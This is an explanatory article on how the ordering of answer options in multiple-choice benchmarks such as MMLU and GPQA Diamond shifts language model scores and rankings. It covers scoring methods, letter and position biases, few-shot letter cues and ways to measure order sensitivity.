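# How the order of answer options affects language model benchmark scores and rankings

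## How a multiple-choice benchmark turns a model's choices into a score

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of candidate answers, that researchers use to compare language models. The options are usually labeled A, B, C and D, and an answer key marks one as correct for each question. A model picks one option per question, and its accuracy is the share of questions where its pick matches the key. Leaderboards rank models by accuracy, and people consult them when deciding which model to use or build on.

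A multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order, and that order should make no difference. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can pick it whether it is option A or option D. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) note in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that reordering can shift human scores too, but typically not by much. The effect on language models can be large. Reordering the options can change which one a model picks, its accuracy, and sometimes which of two models ranks higher. The point at which order affects the score depends on how the evaluator reads the model's choice, and four methods are common.

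### The benchmarks, and which of them are still in use

The best-known benchmark of this kind is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020. Its test set has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition to international law. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. When MMLU came out, most models scored close to that, and the best, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly to 10% on a ten-option question. GPQA Diamond has only 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options. Each question accounts for about half a percentage point of the score, compared with less than a hundredth of a point on MMLU.

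A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. MMLU was saturated early, with the strongest models scoring about 88% by mid-2024. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 of its questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error, so no model could realistically have earned a perfect score. GPQA Diamond took longer to saturate. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, removed it from its Intelligence Index in September 2026 because it had become saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be.

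Most of the tests replacing multiple-choice benchmarks have no answer options. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index in October 2026, none of the nine tests in it was multiple-choice; models write open answers, change code or produce files. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests. Outside the index, the firm still runs two later tests based on the multiple-choice format: Global-MMLU-Lite, which covers several languages, and MMMU Pro, which adds images.

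Option-based tests are now also used to rank "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether to send a customer's message to billing or technical support. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis released the second version of its Decision Index, a leaderboard for these models. One component, HLE-MultiChoice, takes the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines, and adds an option to decline. Another, AA-Symmetry, consists of 120 questions in 440 variations, some of which only reorder the options. AA-Symmetry accounts for 15% of the index, so a model loses points directly if its answers depend on option order.

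### Orderings

An ordering is one arrangement of a question's options. A question with K options has K! orderings, where K! is K × (K − 1) × … × 1. That is 24 for four options, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. The arrangement in the benchmark's dataset is the published order, and an ordinary run of MMLU uses only that order. An evaluator who rearranges the options must update the answer key to reflect any change in the correct option's letter.

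Alzahrani and colleagues tried two ways of reordering the options across a whole benchmark. In one, they applied the same fixed swaps to every question. In the other, they drew new positions at random for each question, with the condition that every option had to move. Of the 24 possible orderings of four options, 9 meet this condition. Because each question can have its own ordering, even a small benchmark has far too many versions to test them all. GPQA Diamond, with 198 four-option questions, has 24 to the power 198, a number with 274 digits. Evaluators can only test a sample of these versions, and the choice of sample affects their results.

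A cheap and popular choice is the set of cyclic orderings. Start from the published order, move the first option to the end, and repeat until the original order returns. Take an invented question, "Which of these planets takes the longest to go round the Sun?", with Neptune as the correct option:

| Cyclic ordering | A | B | C | D | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published order | Mars | Neptune | Venus | Saturn | B |
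| Rotated once | Neptune | Venus | Saturn | Mars | A |
| Rotated twice | Venus | Saturn | Mars | Neptune | D |
| Rotated three times | Saturn | Mars | Neptune | Venus | C |

Each option appears in each position exactly once, so a model that always answered A would get this question right in one of the four orderings, the same rate expected from random guessing. A question with K options needs only K cyclic orderings. On MMLU that means 56,168 prompts, against 337,008 for all 24 orderings. However, rotation mostly preserves which options are next to each other. In the table, Venus comes directly after Neptune in three of the four orderings, and Neptune never comes directly before Mars. If a model's choice depends on an option's neighbours as well as its position, the cyclic orderings cover only part of that dependence. The 24 orderings form six such cycles, and the published order determines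 which one is used.

Reordering the options breaks some questions. "All of the above" makes sense only at the end of the list, and "Both A and B" becomes false, or true for the wrong reason, once A and B are different options. Alzahrani and colleagues went through three MMLU subjects by hand (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts) and rewrote the questions that depended on the order of the options. They used only those three subjects for part of their reordering experiments.

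### Four ways to read a choice

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An evaluator needs a rule to turn these probabilities into a choice of answer, such as B.

The original MMLU work uses symbol scoring. A program builds a prompt from the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", then looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. It takes the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model doesn't generate any text. If a model given the planet question in the published order assigns 0.20 to A, 0.35 to B, 0.05 to C, 0.30 to D and the remaining 0.10 to all other tokens, the program records B, which is correct. It would also record B if the four letters together had a probability of 0.01 and B was still the most probable of them, because it compares the letters only with one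 another.

Under symbol scoring, the order of the options can affect the result in two ways. First, the options are part of the prompt, so reordering them changes the model's input. Second, the program scores a letter, so if the model favors D regardless of which option is there, reordering changes which option benefits.

Hybrid scoring keeps the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the options' texts instead of their letters, such as how probable "Mars" and "Neptune" each are after "Answer:". The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options tend to score lower simply because they are long. An option of two tokens at 0.5 each has a probability of 0.25 and would score below a one-token option at 0.3. The usual correction is to divide the logarithm of the probability by the option's length. Here that amounts to comparing 0.5 with 0.3, so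 the longer option scores higher. Option order can still affect the result, because the prompt lists the options with letters beside them. But a preference for writing "D" cannot directly affect the result, because the program never scores a letter.

Cloze scoring gives each option its own prompt, which contains the question, "Answer:" and that option alone. The program then picks the option with the highest length-corrected probability. ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions with three to five options, was originally scored this way. An option's score does not depend on where the dataset lists it, so order has no effect. But no prompt includes the alternatives, which makes this a different task from choosing among them, and a question that begins "Which of the following" makes less sense.

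In the last method, the model writes an answer, with or without reasoning first, and a program finds the chosen letter in the text. The program may be a set of regular expressions (search patterns such as "The answer is" followed by a letter) or a second language model trained for extraction. Any model that reasons in writing before answering needs this method, because the first token of its output does not indicate its answer. Option order can affect the score through the prompt, as with symbol scoring, and also through the extraction. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an answer to an algebra question in which the model worked through the four options in order and declared each one correct. For that text, a program that keeps the first match would record A and one that keeps the last would record D, whatever those options contain.

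Evaluators still read probabilities directly when they don't want written reasoning. On the Decision Index, decision models return a probability for every option, and Artificial Analysis counts the most probable one as the answer. Ordinary language models on the same leaderboard write a structured output, and a program extracts the choice from it.

### Symbol, hybrid and cloze scoring compared

Alzahrani and colleagues used symbol, hybrid and cloze scoring on the same 11 models, on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The models were all open models from 2023, ranging from the small Phi-2 to models with 70 billion parameters, and included Mistral 7B and the Yi and Llama 2 families. Their absolute scores are now dated, but the comparison between scoring methods is still useful.

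Besides accuracy, they reported RStd, a measure of letter imbalance. It is the standard deviation of a model's accuracies across groups of questions sorted by the letter of the correct option. A model that scores 60% when the correct option is A, 50% when it is B or C, and 40% when it is D has an RStd of about 7 points. The table shows averages over the 11 models, calculated from their individual results without worked examples in the prompt, with the lowest and highest RStd in brackets.

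| Method | MMLU accuracy | MMLU RStd | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 56.5% | 7.7 (3.2–16.1) | 70.7% | 6.9 (0.5–14.1) |
| Hybrid | 44.2% | 3.7 (2.0–5.1) | 57.9% | 5.5 (2.7–9.1) |
| Cloze | 44.2% | 1.6 (1.0–3.8) | 52.1% | 2.4 (1.4–4.1) |

Accuracy depends heavily on the scoring method. On the same MMLU questions, Yi-34B, the strongest model in the group, scored 73.4% with symbol scoring, 59.5% with hybrid scoring and 49.3% with cloze scoring. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the scoring method is reported, and scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

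Symbol scoring gives the highest accuracy on both benchmarks but also the most letter imbalance. One model, Llama 2 7B, scored lower on ARC-Challenge with the options listed (42.4%, RStd 14.1) than without them (46.3%). The imbalance seems to have outweighed the benefit of listing the options.

The RStd in the cloze row is not zero, even though option order cannot affect cloze scores. Questions whose correct option is A may simply be harder than those whose correct option is B. Sampling alone would also produce a spread of about 0.8 points on MMLU, which has roughly 3,500 questions per letter, and a larger spread on the much smaller ARC-Challenge. An RStd of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a model prefers certain letters.

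They recommended replacing symbol scoring with hybrid scoring, which they called an acceptable balance between symbol and cloze scoring. They argued that symbol scoring achieves its accuracy at the expense of bias, while cloze scoring avoids the bias because it is no longer a multiple-choice test, but models tend to score poorly on it. Their data also favor hybrid scoring over cloze scoring if the purpose is to tell models apart, because it separates their scores more. On MMLU, scores ranged from 40.4% to 49.3% with cloze scoring, 37.7% to 59.5% with hybrid scoring, and 41.8% to 73.4% with symbol scoring.

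The case for hybrid scoring is weaker than the averages suggest. On MMLU, it lowered the imbalance for nine of the 11 models, but seven of them scored even lower than they did with cloze scoring. On ARC-Challenge, the imbalance rose for six models, stayed level for one and fell for four, all of them Llama 2 models whose large drops pull the average down. Accuracy under hybrid scoring also still depended on option order. When the team shuffled the options in the three hand-checked subjects, the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.3. Alzahrani and colleagues concede that their recommendation is not completely robust. Across all their experiments, small changes to option order, symbols or scoring moved models by up to eight places in the MMLU ranking.

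A smaller change, putting five worked examples before each question, removed some of the bias toward particular options. With symbol scoring on MMLU, RStd fell from 7.7 to 5.2 and average accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%.

### The extraction method changes the score too

Written answers bring a difficulty of their own, since somebody has to decide what the model answered. Molfese and colleagues write accuracy in a way that makes this explicit:

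Acc(f, s) = (1/N) × the number of questions i for which ĉᵢ = aᵢ

Here N is the number of questions, aᵢ is the correct option for question i, and ĉᵢ is the choice that extraction method s finds in model f's output. Accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the extraction method.

One study tested how much the method of extracting answers affects scores by running eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 hand-checked MMLU questions. It extracted the models' answers with regular expressions and with xFinder, a language model fine-tuned for the task. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, the average scores were nearly equal, at 57.7% with regular expressions and 58.0% with xFinder. When the prompt asked the models to reason first, regular expressions gave 57.6% and xFinder 60.3% on the same responses. Much of the difference came from the 8.2% of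 answers that the regular expressions failed to extract.

A gap of 2.7 points is enough to reverse a conclusion. With reasoning, these models scored no better than with the fixed format when regular expressions extracted the answers (57.6% against 57.7%), but 2.3 points better when xFinder did. Likewise, if the prompt or extractor changes between two option orders, the difference in score reflects that change as well as the effect of order.

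Four people then read 1,000 of the outputs and recorded what each model had chosen. On answers with reasoning, they agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 97.0 (multiplied by 100, so that 100 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement with the human readings was 89.7 for the larger version of xFinder, 90.3 for the smaller and 84.3 for regular expressions. Symbol scoring, which reads only the probabilities of the first token, agreed well with the human readings when the prompt fixed the format (94.1) and poorly when it left the format open (74.7). The letter with the highest first-token probability therefore differs fairly often from the model's final answer.

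xFinder comes closest to the human readings, but its errors are awkward ones. Molfese and colleagues assembled 1,000 texts in which the reasoning supports one option and the last line names another, which a human reader would mark as no valid answer. The larger version of xFinder flagged 1.9% of them. They also fed it ambiguous texts that settled on no option at all. Depending on the wording, it still assigned a letter in 15% to 59% of the MMLU-Redux cases, and between 68% and 75% of those letters were correct, far above the 25% that guessing would give. The extractor had begun to answer the questions itself, and in a real evaluation the model under test would have received the credit.

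## Why reordering the options changes the answer

Even when an evaluator reads every answer correctly, a language model's answer can depend on the order of the options. This happens when the model favors some letters or positions regardless of which options appear there, and its top candidates are close enough for that preference to decide between them.

### A content score plus a letter bonus

A simple formula captures how the two combine:

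total score of an option = content score + letter bonus

The content score reflects how well the option's text answers the question, and it stays the same wherever the option appears. The bonus depends on the option's letter. The language model picks the option with the highest sum of the two.

Suppose a language model answering the earlier planet question gives Neptune, the correct option, a content score of 2.0, Saturn 1.8, and Mars and Venus 0 each. It also gives a bonus of 0.5 to whichever option is labeled A.

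| Option at A | Orderings | Neptune's total | Saturn's total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 6 | 2.5 | 1.8 | Neptune |
| Saturn | 6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | Saturn |
| Mars or Venus | 12 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Neptune |

The language model answers correctly in 18 of the 24 orderings and is wrong only when Saturn is at A. Mars and Venus get the same bonus at A, but it raises their scores only to 0.5, which is too low to win. If the bonus were 0.1, the model would choose Neptune in every ordering. In general, the model switches from the option with the highest content score to a rival when the rival's bonus exceeds that option's bonus by more than the gap between their content scores.

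A letter bonus can also produce correct answers. If Saturn scored 2.0 on content and Neptune 1.8, the language model would answer correctly only in the six orderings with Neptune at A. A benchmark that happened to list Neptune first would overstate the model's knowledge.

Without any bonus, the content scores above correspond to probabilities of 48% for Neptune, 39% for Saturn and 6.5% each for Mars and Venus. Because the scores are on a logarithmic scale, adding a bonus of 0.5 to an option multiplies its odds against each of the others by about 1.65. With Saturn at A, the bonus raises Saturn's probability to 52% and lowers Neptune's to 38%.

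In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used the same idea, but with multiplication. They treated the probability of a letter as the model's prior preference for that letter times its belief about the content beside it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. They assumed that reordering a question's options changes neither the preference nor the belief, though the preference may differ between questions.

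In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The published order was heat, light, solar, electrical, and the model correctly answered A. It also answered A in the other three cyclic orderings, which meant choosing electrical, solar and light in turn. An ordinary benchmark run would have counted the question as correct, although the model got it wrong in three of the four orderings.

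The probabilities show how strongly the model favored A. In the three wrong cases, nearly all the probability went to heat and whichever answer was at A. When solar was at A, it received 0.56 and heat received 0.44. When solar was at D, it received at most about 0.01. If the formula holds here and B, C and D carry equal bonuses, being at A multiplied solar's odds against heat by more than fifty.

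### Letter preference and position preference

In an ordinary prompt, A is always first and D always last. A model that often picks D may favor the letter (a letter preference) or whatever comes last (a position preference). *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered D on 22 of 50 questions and A on only 8, although the correct letters were probably close to evenly spread. Either preference could explain those counts, and shuffling the option texts while the letters stay in place wouldn't show which one does, because the last option would still be D.

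The distinction between letter and position preferences makes little difference when measuring how much order matters. As Ok and colleagues note, the two preferences coincide under cyclic orderings, so one bonus per letter can represent both. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. For example, replacing the letters with dashes could remove a letter preference but not a position preference.

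Zheng and colleagues first confirmed that models favor some letters. They used 1,000 MMLU questions, 250 with the correct answer at each letter. Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, 32.3% of the time. They then changed the prompts in two ways to find out whether the letters or their positions were responsible.

One change was to shuffle the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter then appears at every position, and a pure position preference can no longer favor any one letter. The other was to remove the letters and have the model choose an option's text, which leaves only position to favor. They measured the remaining imbalance with RStd. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

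| Prompt | MMLU RStd | MMLU accuracy | ARC-Challenge RStd | ARC-Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

The imbalance persisted after the shuffling but almost disappeared when the letters were removed. Zheng and colleagues, who tested 20 models in all, concluded that letter preference is a primary cause. They also found an irregular position preference. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still showed a pronounced imbalance without the letters. For Llama 2 13B and 70B, the imbalance rose slightly on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, perhaps because the letter and position preferences had partly canceled each other out.

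However, removing the letters from the prompt also changes how the models answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out a whole option, and for the open models the team compared the probabilities of the option texts. RStd could therefore have dropped because the models no longer had to produce a letter, rather than because the prompt no longer contained any. Producing the letter does seem to matter a good deal, since Alzahrani and colleagues roughly halved the average imbalance on MMLU with hybrid scoring, which keeps the letters in the prompt but doesn't require the model to answer with one.

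Alzahrani and colleagues also repeated the shuffling test on their 11 models. They judged it inconclusive about position preference because the change in RStd varied so much across models. They then replaced A to D with rare symbols with no natural order, such as § and œ. The models still favored some symbols over others, and shuffling the symbols changed the imbalance unpredictably.

The rare-symbol test used only the three hand-checked MMLU subjects, about 300 questions. With about 75 questions per symbol, accuracy for each symbol has a standard error of nearly six points. RStd could therefore change by several points by chance alone, so the test is too small to support strong conclusions about any single model.

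Together, the experiments show that option letters strongly affect the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and many other models from 2023. They don't establish how much of the effect generally comes from letters and how much from positions, and there may be no general split, since it seems to differ between models.

### Uncertainty between the leading options

In the formula, a bonus changes the answer only when the scores for two options' contents are close. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, had similarly conjectured that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top choices and a positional bias, which depends on the question, decides between them. They call the bias positional, but their options were always labeled in order from A, so it could equally be a preference for certain letters.

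They tested GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT, which didn't report probabilities, so their evidence for uncertainty is indirect:

- Benchmarks on which the models made more errors were also more sensitive to order.
- More than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 was sensitive to order were also sensitive for InstructGPT. Many had two options with similar meanings. One asks what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and the top choices were "overpriced" and "expensive".
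- When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions.

Answer changes are partly linked to errors by definition, because a model that is right in every ordering never changes its answer. The 94% is hard to interpret without the corresponding rate for questions whose answers didn't change, because a model might answer yes to almost any question.

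Their experiments with placement are more informative. They identified each model's two leading candidates by asking it to rank the options by probability. They also measured a sensitivity gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst orderings of each question's options, as chosen by someone who knows the answers. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, moving only the two leading candidates to the most influential places reproduced 63% of this gap for GPT-4 and 72% for InstructGPT. Fixing the two candidates in neighboring places and reordering the rest reproduced only 23% and 38%. Most of the effect therefore came from where the two leading options were placed, as the formula predicts.

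Order usually had the most influence when the model's leading candidate and its rival were at or near opposite ends of the list. A bonus that rises or falls steadily down the list would produce this pattern, because it differs most between the two ends and least between neighbors. GPT-4 was more likely to choose its leading candidate when it came well before the rival, while InstructGPT was more likely to do so when it came well after.

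Ok and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty directly, using 41 open models whose probabilities they could read. They ran 12 benchmarks in every cyclic ordering of the options and counted a question as flipping if the content of the chosen option changed at least once. For the benchmarks with four or more options, they then checked whether the probability gap between the top two options in the published order could identify the flipping questions.

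Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means the gap is no better than chance at telling the two groups apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The median AUC across pairs of model and benchmark was 0.85.

This is partly because stable questions are often easy ones, which a model answers correctly and with confidence. The median AUC was 0.88 against stable questions that the model got right, and 0.70 against stable questions that it got wrong in every ordering. The gap is a much weaker signal in the second case, but 0.70 is still well above 0.5, so the gap does more than separate easy questions from hard ones.

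The measured gap also differs from the gap in the formula because it comes from probabilities in one ordering, which already include any letter bonus. In the planet example, the content scores differ by 0.2, but an evaluator would measure a gap of 0.7 with Neptune at A and 0.3 with Saturn at A. Ok and colleagues leave open whether a model's internal uncertainty causes the flips.

They also found support for the letter bonus. They used 5% of the questions to estimate how strongly each model favored each letter. On the remaining questions, the answers that changed with the ordering tended toward those same letters. On four-option benchmarks, the median cosine similarity between the two patterns was 0.87, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity dropped to −0.10 when the team reassigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters.

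A single set of bonuses per model is too simple, though. If the same bonuses applied to every question, correcting for them would stop the flipping, except for flips caused by estimation error. When Ok and colleagues made such a correction, the share of flipping questions barely changed. The preference may vary from question to question, as conjectured in 2023, or the content scores may shift with the ordering. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

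### Worked examples can add a letter cue

Many benchmark prompts include a few solved questions before the one being tested. These examples show the model what an answer should look like, but the model can also pick up on the sequence of correct letters in them.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, isolated this effect with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four options, also random words, and the team marked one as correct at random. The questions have no real answers, so accuracy should be about 25%. The team gave 13 open models of roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters five worked examples and then a test question. In the original random ordering, all 13 scored about 25%.

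The team then moved the correct option to the same letter in the examples and in the test question, trying each of the four letters in turn. Some models scored above 95% by following the pattern of answers in the examples, without having learned anything about the questions. In the formula, the options' content scores are about equal, so even a small bonus from the examples decides the answer.

A fixed letter preference could not produce this result. A model that always answers A scores 100% when every correct option is at A and 0% when every correct option is at B, C or D, for an average of 25% across the four positions. Any other preference that ignores the examples gives the same average. Every model in the experiment averaged at least 40%, so all of them were using the examples to some extent.

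The models followed the pattern in different ways. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b explicitly cited the examples' answers in its reasoning about the test question. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B didn't mention them but still scored consistently above 50%. Google's Gemma 3 27B followed the pattern less reliably, with a median score of about 50%. When the team replaced the letters with dashes and had the models write out the option's text, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25%.

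NonsenseQA shows that models can use the cue, but not how much it inflates real scores, because ordinary benchmarks don't line up the examples with the test question like this. A fixed set of examples can still skew scores on an ordinary benchmark if some letters are correct more often than others. In a test by Alzahrani and colleagues, Llama 2 7B scored 22.0% on three MMLU subjects when the correct answer to all five examples was A, and 34.3% when it was D.

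They also report that such examples lowered the scores of four models by 12 to 28 points. That comparison looks unsound because the baseline appears to be the score on all of MMLU, while the new scores cover only the three subjects, which are hard. The same models did about as badly on those subjects with no examples.

More recent models show the effect with ordinary examples too. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved every correct option in MMLU to the same letter, repeated this for each of the four letters, and compared the accuracies. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 15.3 points with no examples and 56.9 with five examples from a widely used set. The gap rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, but fell from 3.6 to 2.2 for GPT-5.2.

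Adding examples to the prompt doesn't push all models in the same direction. Alzahrani and colleagues found that five examples reduced letter imbalance on average across 11 models. Examples can also change which letter a model favors. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 30B avoided C without examples but favored it with five.

### What remains unknown inside the model

The formula describes what comes out of a language model. It doesn't say how the model computes the answer or where the bonus arises.

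Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Right after the last option, probes could predict which option the model would choose. They could predict that option's letter only later, just before the answer.

The letters were reassigned at random, with the option texts left in place, to check that the position of the chosen text and its letter were separate signals. At the end of the option list, the probe still identified the position of the chosen text but not its new letter. Just before the answer, it identified the new letter but not the position. The models seem to choose a text first and attach the letter afterwards.

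That fits poorly with the formula, in which content and letter count toward a single total. If a model had firmly chosen an option's content before considering the letters, a letter preference could change the answer only by making it attach the wrong letter. But the early signal doesn't seem to control the answer by itself. When Wong and colleagues copied it from one run into another at the end of the list, the output hardly changed, while copying the signal at the last token before the answer had a strong effect. A letter preference could still enter between those two points. They did not test for letter or position preferences, so their results don't show where one would arise.

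In Llama 3.2 3B, the internal representation of an option's label depended mostly on the option's place in the list, while in Qwen3-8B, place and letter were more entangled. If other models also differ in this way, it could help explain why attempts to separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions give different results for different models.

Other work has linked letter preference to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. *Anchored Answers* (2024) examined GPT-2, a 2019 model that strongly favors A, and found that the heads most responsible were near the final layers. In one example, such a head gave more weight to the letter A than to the correct letter, B. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) cites a 2025 study that also identified heads contributing to a preference for certain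 option symbols. Identifying these heads doesn't explain why training produced the preference.

One proposed reason that models favor certain option letters is that those letters are more common in text. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that "A" may be more common in English than "D". That can't be the whole explanation, because many models don't favor A. In tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, Llama 2 7B did best when the correct option was at A, but its chat version did best at B. Zheng and colleagues expected models trained on the same data to share a preference, but found no consistent pattern within the Llama family. They suspect that the preference comes from an interaction between the training data, its order and the size of the model. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers often don't publish their training data.

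## What the standard deviation across orderings measures

Whatever causes a letter preference, an evaluator can measure how much option order matters to a score by running the same benchmark several times with the options in different orders. Each run gives one accuracy. The standard deviation of these accuracies is the order SD, and it describes how far a single run typically falls from their mean. For M runs with accuracies A₁ to A_M and mean Ā:

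order SD = √( [(A₁ − Ā)² + … + (A_M − Ā)²] / (M − 1) )

*AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for AI agents, tested five models on six datasets under five random orderings. The average accuracies were 56.0%, 54.8%, 57.0%, 51.7% and 54.5%, with a mean of 54.8%. The squared differences from the mean total about 16, so the order SD is the square root of 16/4, or 2.0 points (the paper reports about 1.9). Running only the fourth ordering would have given a score 3.1 points below the mean, and the mean alone doesn't show that scores can vary this much.

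Dividing by M − 1 is usual when the orderings are a random sample from a larger set. Dividing by M is more natural when the runs cover every case of interest, such as placing the correct option at each of the four letters. The choice matters when there are few runs. With four runs, dividing by M − 1 gives a standard deviation 15% larger than dividing by M.

### Shuffling each question independently

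The standard deviation across orderings means little unless the evaluator explains how the orderings were chosen. Evaluators often shuffle each question's options separately, so A and C might trade places in question 1 while D moves to the front in question 2.

Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and let p be the share of a question's orderings in which it answers correctly. For the planet question, where the model was right in 18 of 24 orderings, p is 0.75. In a randomly shuffled run, a question scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a score is p(1 − p). The shuffles are independent, so the variances add up. Accuracy is the total divided by the number of questions N, which divides the variance by N²:

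variance of accuracy = (sum of p(1 − p) over all questions) / N²

The order SD is the square root of this. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing, while a question with p = 0.5 contributes the maximum of 0.25.

If 20% of the questions on a 1,000-question benchmark have p = 0.5 and the rest are stable, each of the 200 unstable questions contributes p(1 − p) = 0.25, for a total of 50. Dividing by 1,000² gives a variance of 0.00005, or an order SD of 0.7 points. With the same proportions, the order SD would be 1.6 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 0.2 points on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. The model is equally sensitive to order in all three cases, but the gains and losses from shuffling individual questions cancel out more on a larger benchmark.

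The formula also helps distinguish models with the same mean accuracy. An average of 50% can describe two very different models, as Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*. The first model answers the same half of the questions correctly in every ordering and always gets the rest wrong. The second has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. On 1,000 questions, the order SD is 0 for the first model and 1.6 points for the second.

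Since no question can contribute more than 0.25, the order SD under independent shuffling cannot exceed 50/√N points, which is 3.6 points for GPQA Diamond and 0.42 for MMLU. A program that ignored the questions and always answered A would have p = 0.25 on every question and an order SD of 0.37 points on MMLU. This design therefore almost guarantees a small order SD on a large benchmark, however the model answers.

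### Putting every correct option at one letter

A harsher design is to put every correct option at A in one run, at B in the next, and so on, because a model's preference for one letter then helps or hurts it on all the questions at once.

Alzahrani and colleagues did this on all of MMLU, without worked examples. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of their 11 models. The means and order SDs are calculated from their results. The SD calculation divides by 4 rather than 3 because the four letters are the full set, not a sample.

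| Model | Correct at A | At B | At C | At D | Mean | Order SD | Published order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 16.4 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 36.7 | 56.7 | 71.8 | 42.6 | 52.0 | 13.6 | 53.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 49.8 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 53.0 | 3.3 | 53.5 |
| Yi-34B | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 73.3 | 4.4 | 73.4 |

(Dividing by 3 instead would give 18.9 for Llama 2 7B and 5.1 for Yi-34B.)

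Llama 2 13B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct have nearly the same mean, but Llama's order SD is four times as large. The difference is not visible in their scores in the published order either, because that order spreads the correct options over all four letters. A preference for one letter makes a model get some questions right and others wrong, so its score stays close to the mean.

Unlike the SD from independent shuffling, this one doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows. Ok and colleagues show why by splitting the questions into two groups. If the runs use the cyclic orderings, then

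accuracy with the correct option at a given letter = S + F × h

where S is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every cyclic ordering, F is the share on which its choice changes, and h is its accuracy on the changing questions when the correct option is at that letter. Only h varies from letter to letter. A benchmark with ten times as many questions of the same kind would have about the same S, F and h, and so about the same spread.

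Some of the spread in the table may come from damaged questions, because Alzahrani and colleagues rewrote options such as "all of the above" in only three of the 57 subjects. Hanna and Feng (*A, B, C, or Stable?*, 2026) found such options in 78 of 1,140 MMLU questions, or 6.8%. If that share holds for the full benchmark, damaged questions could account for at most about 7 points of the difference between any two letters. That is a large part of the 12-point gap between Yi-34B's best and worst letters, but a small part of Llama 2 7B's 43-point gap.

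Newer work also uses this design, sometimes under a name that doesn't make it clear. Nowak and colleagues report a "standard deviation between different permutations of answers", but their permutations are the published order and versions that place the correct option at each letter. On every benchmark except GPQA, they also move the correct options in the worked examples, as they did with NonsenseQA. Their main result is a threefold reduction in variance, which means the SD is about 1.7 times smaller, since variance is the square of the SD.

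### Rotating all the questions together

The evaluator can also apply the same rotation to every question, giving four runs for a four-option benchmark. How much a letter preference makes the score vary between runs depends on the answer key. If exactly a quarter of the correct options are at each letter, every rotation keeps that balance, and a preference for A helps on the same number of questions in each run. If all the correct options start at A, each run has all of them at a single letter, which changes from run to run.

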